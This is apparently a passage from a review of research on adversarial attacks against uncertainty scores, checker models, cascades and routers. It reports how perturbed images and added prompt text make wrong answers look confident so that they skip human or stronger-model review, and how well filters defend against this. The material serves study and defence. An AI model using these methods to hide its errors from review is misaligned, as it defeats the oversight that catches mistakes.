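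In 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and question set, the ROC-AUC fell below 0.5, so the model was usually more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. The remaining combination scored 0.52, not clearly better than guessing. This attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker who doesn't know can use the model's original confidence as a guide. On the two scores Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this way, the ROC-AUC still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

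Training the probes to resist the attack made them less useful on ordinary images. On one set of questions for Google's Gemma model, stronger training raised a probe's ROC-AUC under attack from 0.06 to 0.39 but lowered it on ordinary images from 0.87 to 0.63. The researchers trained only the probes, but retraining the whole model might work better.

A separate model that checked the answers was harder to defeat. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.66 on ordinary images and 0.57 on images made to attack only the answering model. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's score, and to 0.29 when the attacker had full access to the checker. Denying the attacker access to the checker therefore helps, but the checker wasn't very accurate even on ordinary images.

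The attack worked less well on long answers. On two of the four models, the probes still had a ROC-AUC of about 0.6 under attack, though token probability failed on all four. Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not explain the difference between the models. They also didn't test scores computed from several sampled answers, so even this study doesn't show how well semantic entropy would work under attack.

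### What is different about text

Text is discrete, which helps the defender. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but has to replace a token with a different one. Search methods therefore use gradients only to suggest replacements, then test them. Jain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a leading attack on language models required 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, and they used that attack's budget of 513,000 model evaluations in their own tests. But Formento and colleagues' word-replacement attack needed only dozens of queries, and if a model accepts images, the attacker can again adjust continuous values.

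The lack of an agreed distortion limit helps the attacker. With images, researchers usually require changes too small for people to notice. Jain and colleagues argued that such a limit makes little sense for chat models, because nobody inspects the prompts and the attacker can add as much text as the model will accept. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. If a question has a right answer, the altered version must still have the same one, so Formento and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.84 between the original and altered texts. However, a similarity score doesn't guarantee that a person would give both texts the same answer, and studies with different rules are hard to compare.

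An attacker who sees only the model's text has no gradients or token probabilities, which helps the defender. But the attacker can recover some of this information from the model's stated confidence, and can estimate entropy by sampling repeatedly. The attacker can also build an attack on an open model and try it on the target. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' altered images transferred poorly between models, but some text attacks on systems of several models transferred well.

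### When confident answers skip review

Uncertainty scores often determine whether an answer gets checked. A company might send high-uncertainty answers to a person, or use a cheap model first and a stronger one only when the cheap model's uncertainty is high. An attacker who lowers the uncertainty score of a wrong answer therefore evades the detector and also prevents the review that would have corrected the mistake.

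Khanmohammadi and colleagues simulated a system that accepts only confident answers. They set the confidence threshold so that the system accepted 10% of wrong answers on ordinary images. In the worst case, their attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the system would normally reject 180 of them. If an attacker altered every image with that success rate, the system would reject only about 27. When the attack targeted the confidence score directly, accepting every answer would have been more accurate than using the threshold in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

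In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked cascades, in which a small model answers first and a separate decision model judges whether to pass the question to a larger one. They added text to the prompt in alternating parts, one that made the small model answer incorrectly and one that influenced the decision model. For the second part, they preferred changes that left the wrong answer in place. The table shows accuracy in one cascade when the attacker had full access.

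| Component | Before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 48% | 16% |
| Large model, used alone | 76% | 63% |
| Decision model | 86.5% | 18% |
| Whole cascade | 78% | 21% |

The large model on its own would still have answered 63% of the questions correctly. But the decision model was wrong on 82% of all the questions. At most 16% can have been cases where it sent a question to the large model even though the small model had answered correctly, so it accepted a wrong answer from the small model on at least 66%. The largest relative drop in accuracy across all the tests was 84.6%.

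The attacks also transferred to three cascades of commercial models whose inner workings the attacker couldn't see, reducing accuracy from 91–94% to 74–76%. The decision model in these experiments was trained to judge answers, so the results don't directly measure how well a cascade based on token probabilities or semantic entropy would resist such attacks.

Attackers can also make a system send too many questions for review. *RerouteGuard* (2026) distinguishes attacks that send easy questions to an expensive model from those that send hard questions to a weak one. In Sun and colleagues' tests, an attack that forced questions onward increased the cost by up to 148.9%. *Forced Deferral* (2026) describes a patterned border that an attacker can add to many different images to lower a small model's confidence, so that more questions go to the stronger model.

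Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) used a similar attack on text in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. A router reads only the question and chooses a model before any model has answered. The researchers found short strings that made routers choose the stronger model whatever the question was. Some of these strings had low enough perplexity to make filtering ineffective.

Filters also helped only partly against Sun and colleagues' attack. On news headlines, the attack reduced a cascade's accuracy from 78% to 23%, and a perplexity filter raised it to 42%. The strictest version of that filter stopped 62.5% of the attacks but also interfered with about a quarter of ordinary prompts. A filter for prompts with unusually few characters per token stopped up to 79% of the same attacks, but at that setting it interfered with 45.5% of ordinary prompts. Sun and colleagues did not report an attack designed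 to evade either filter.
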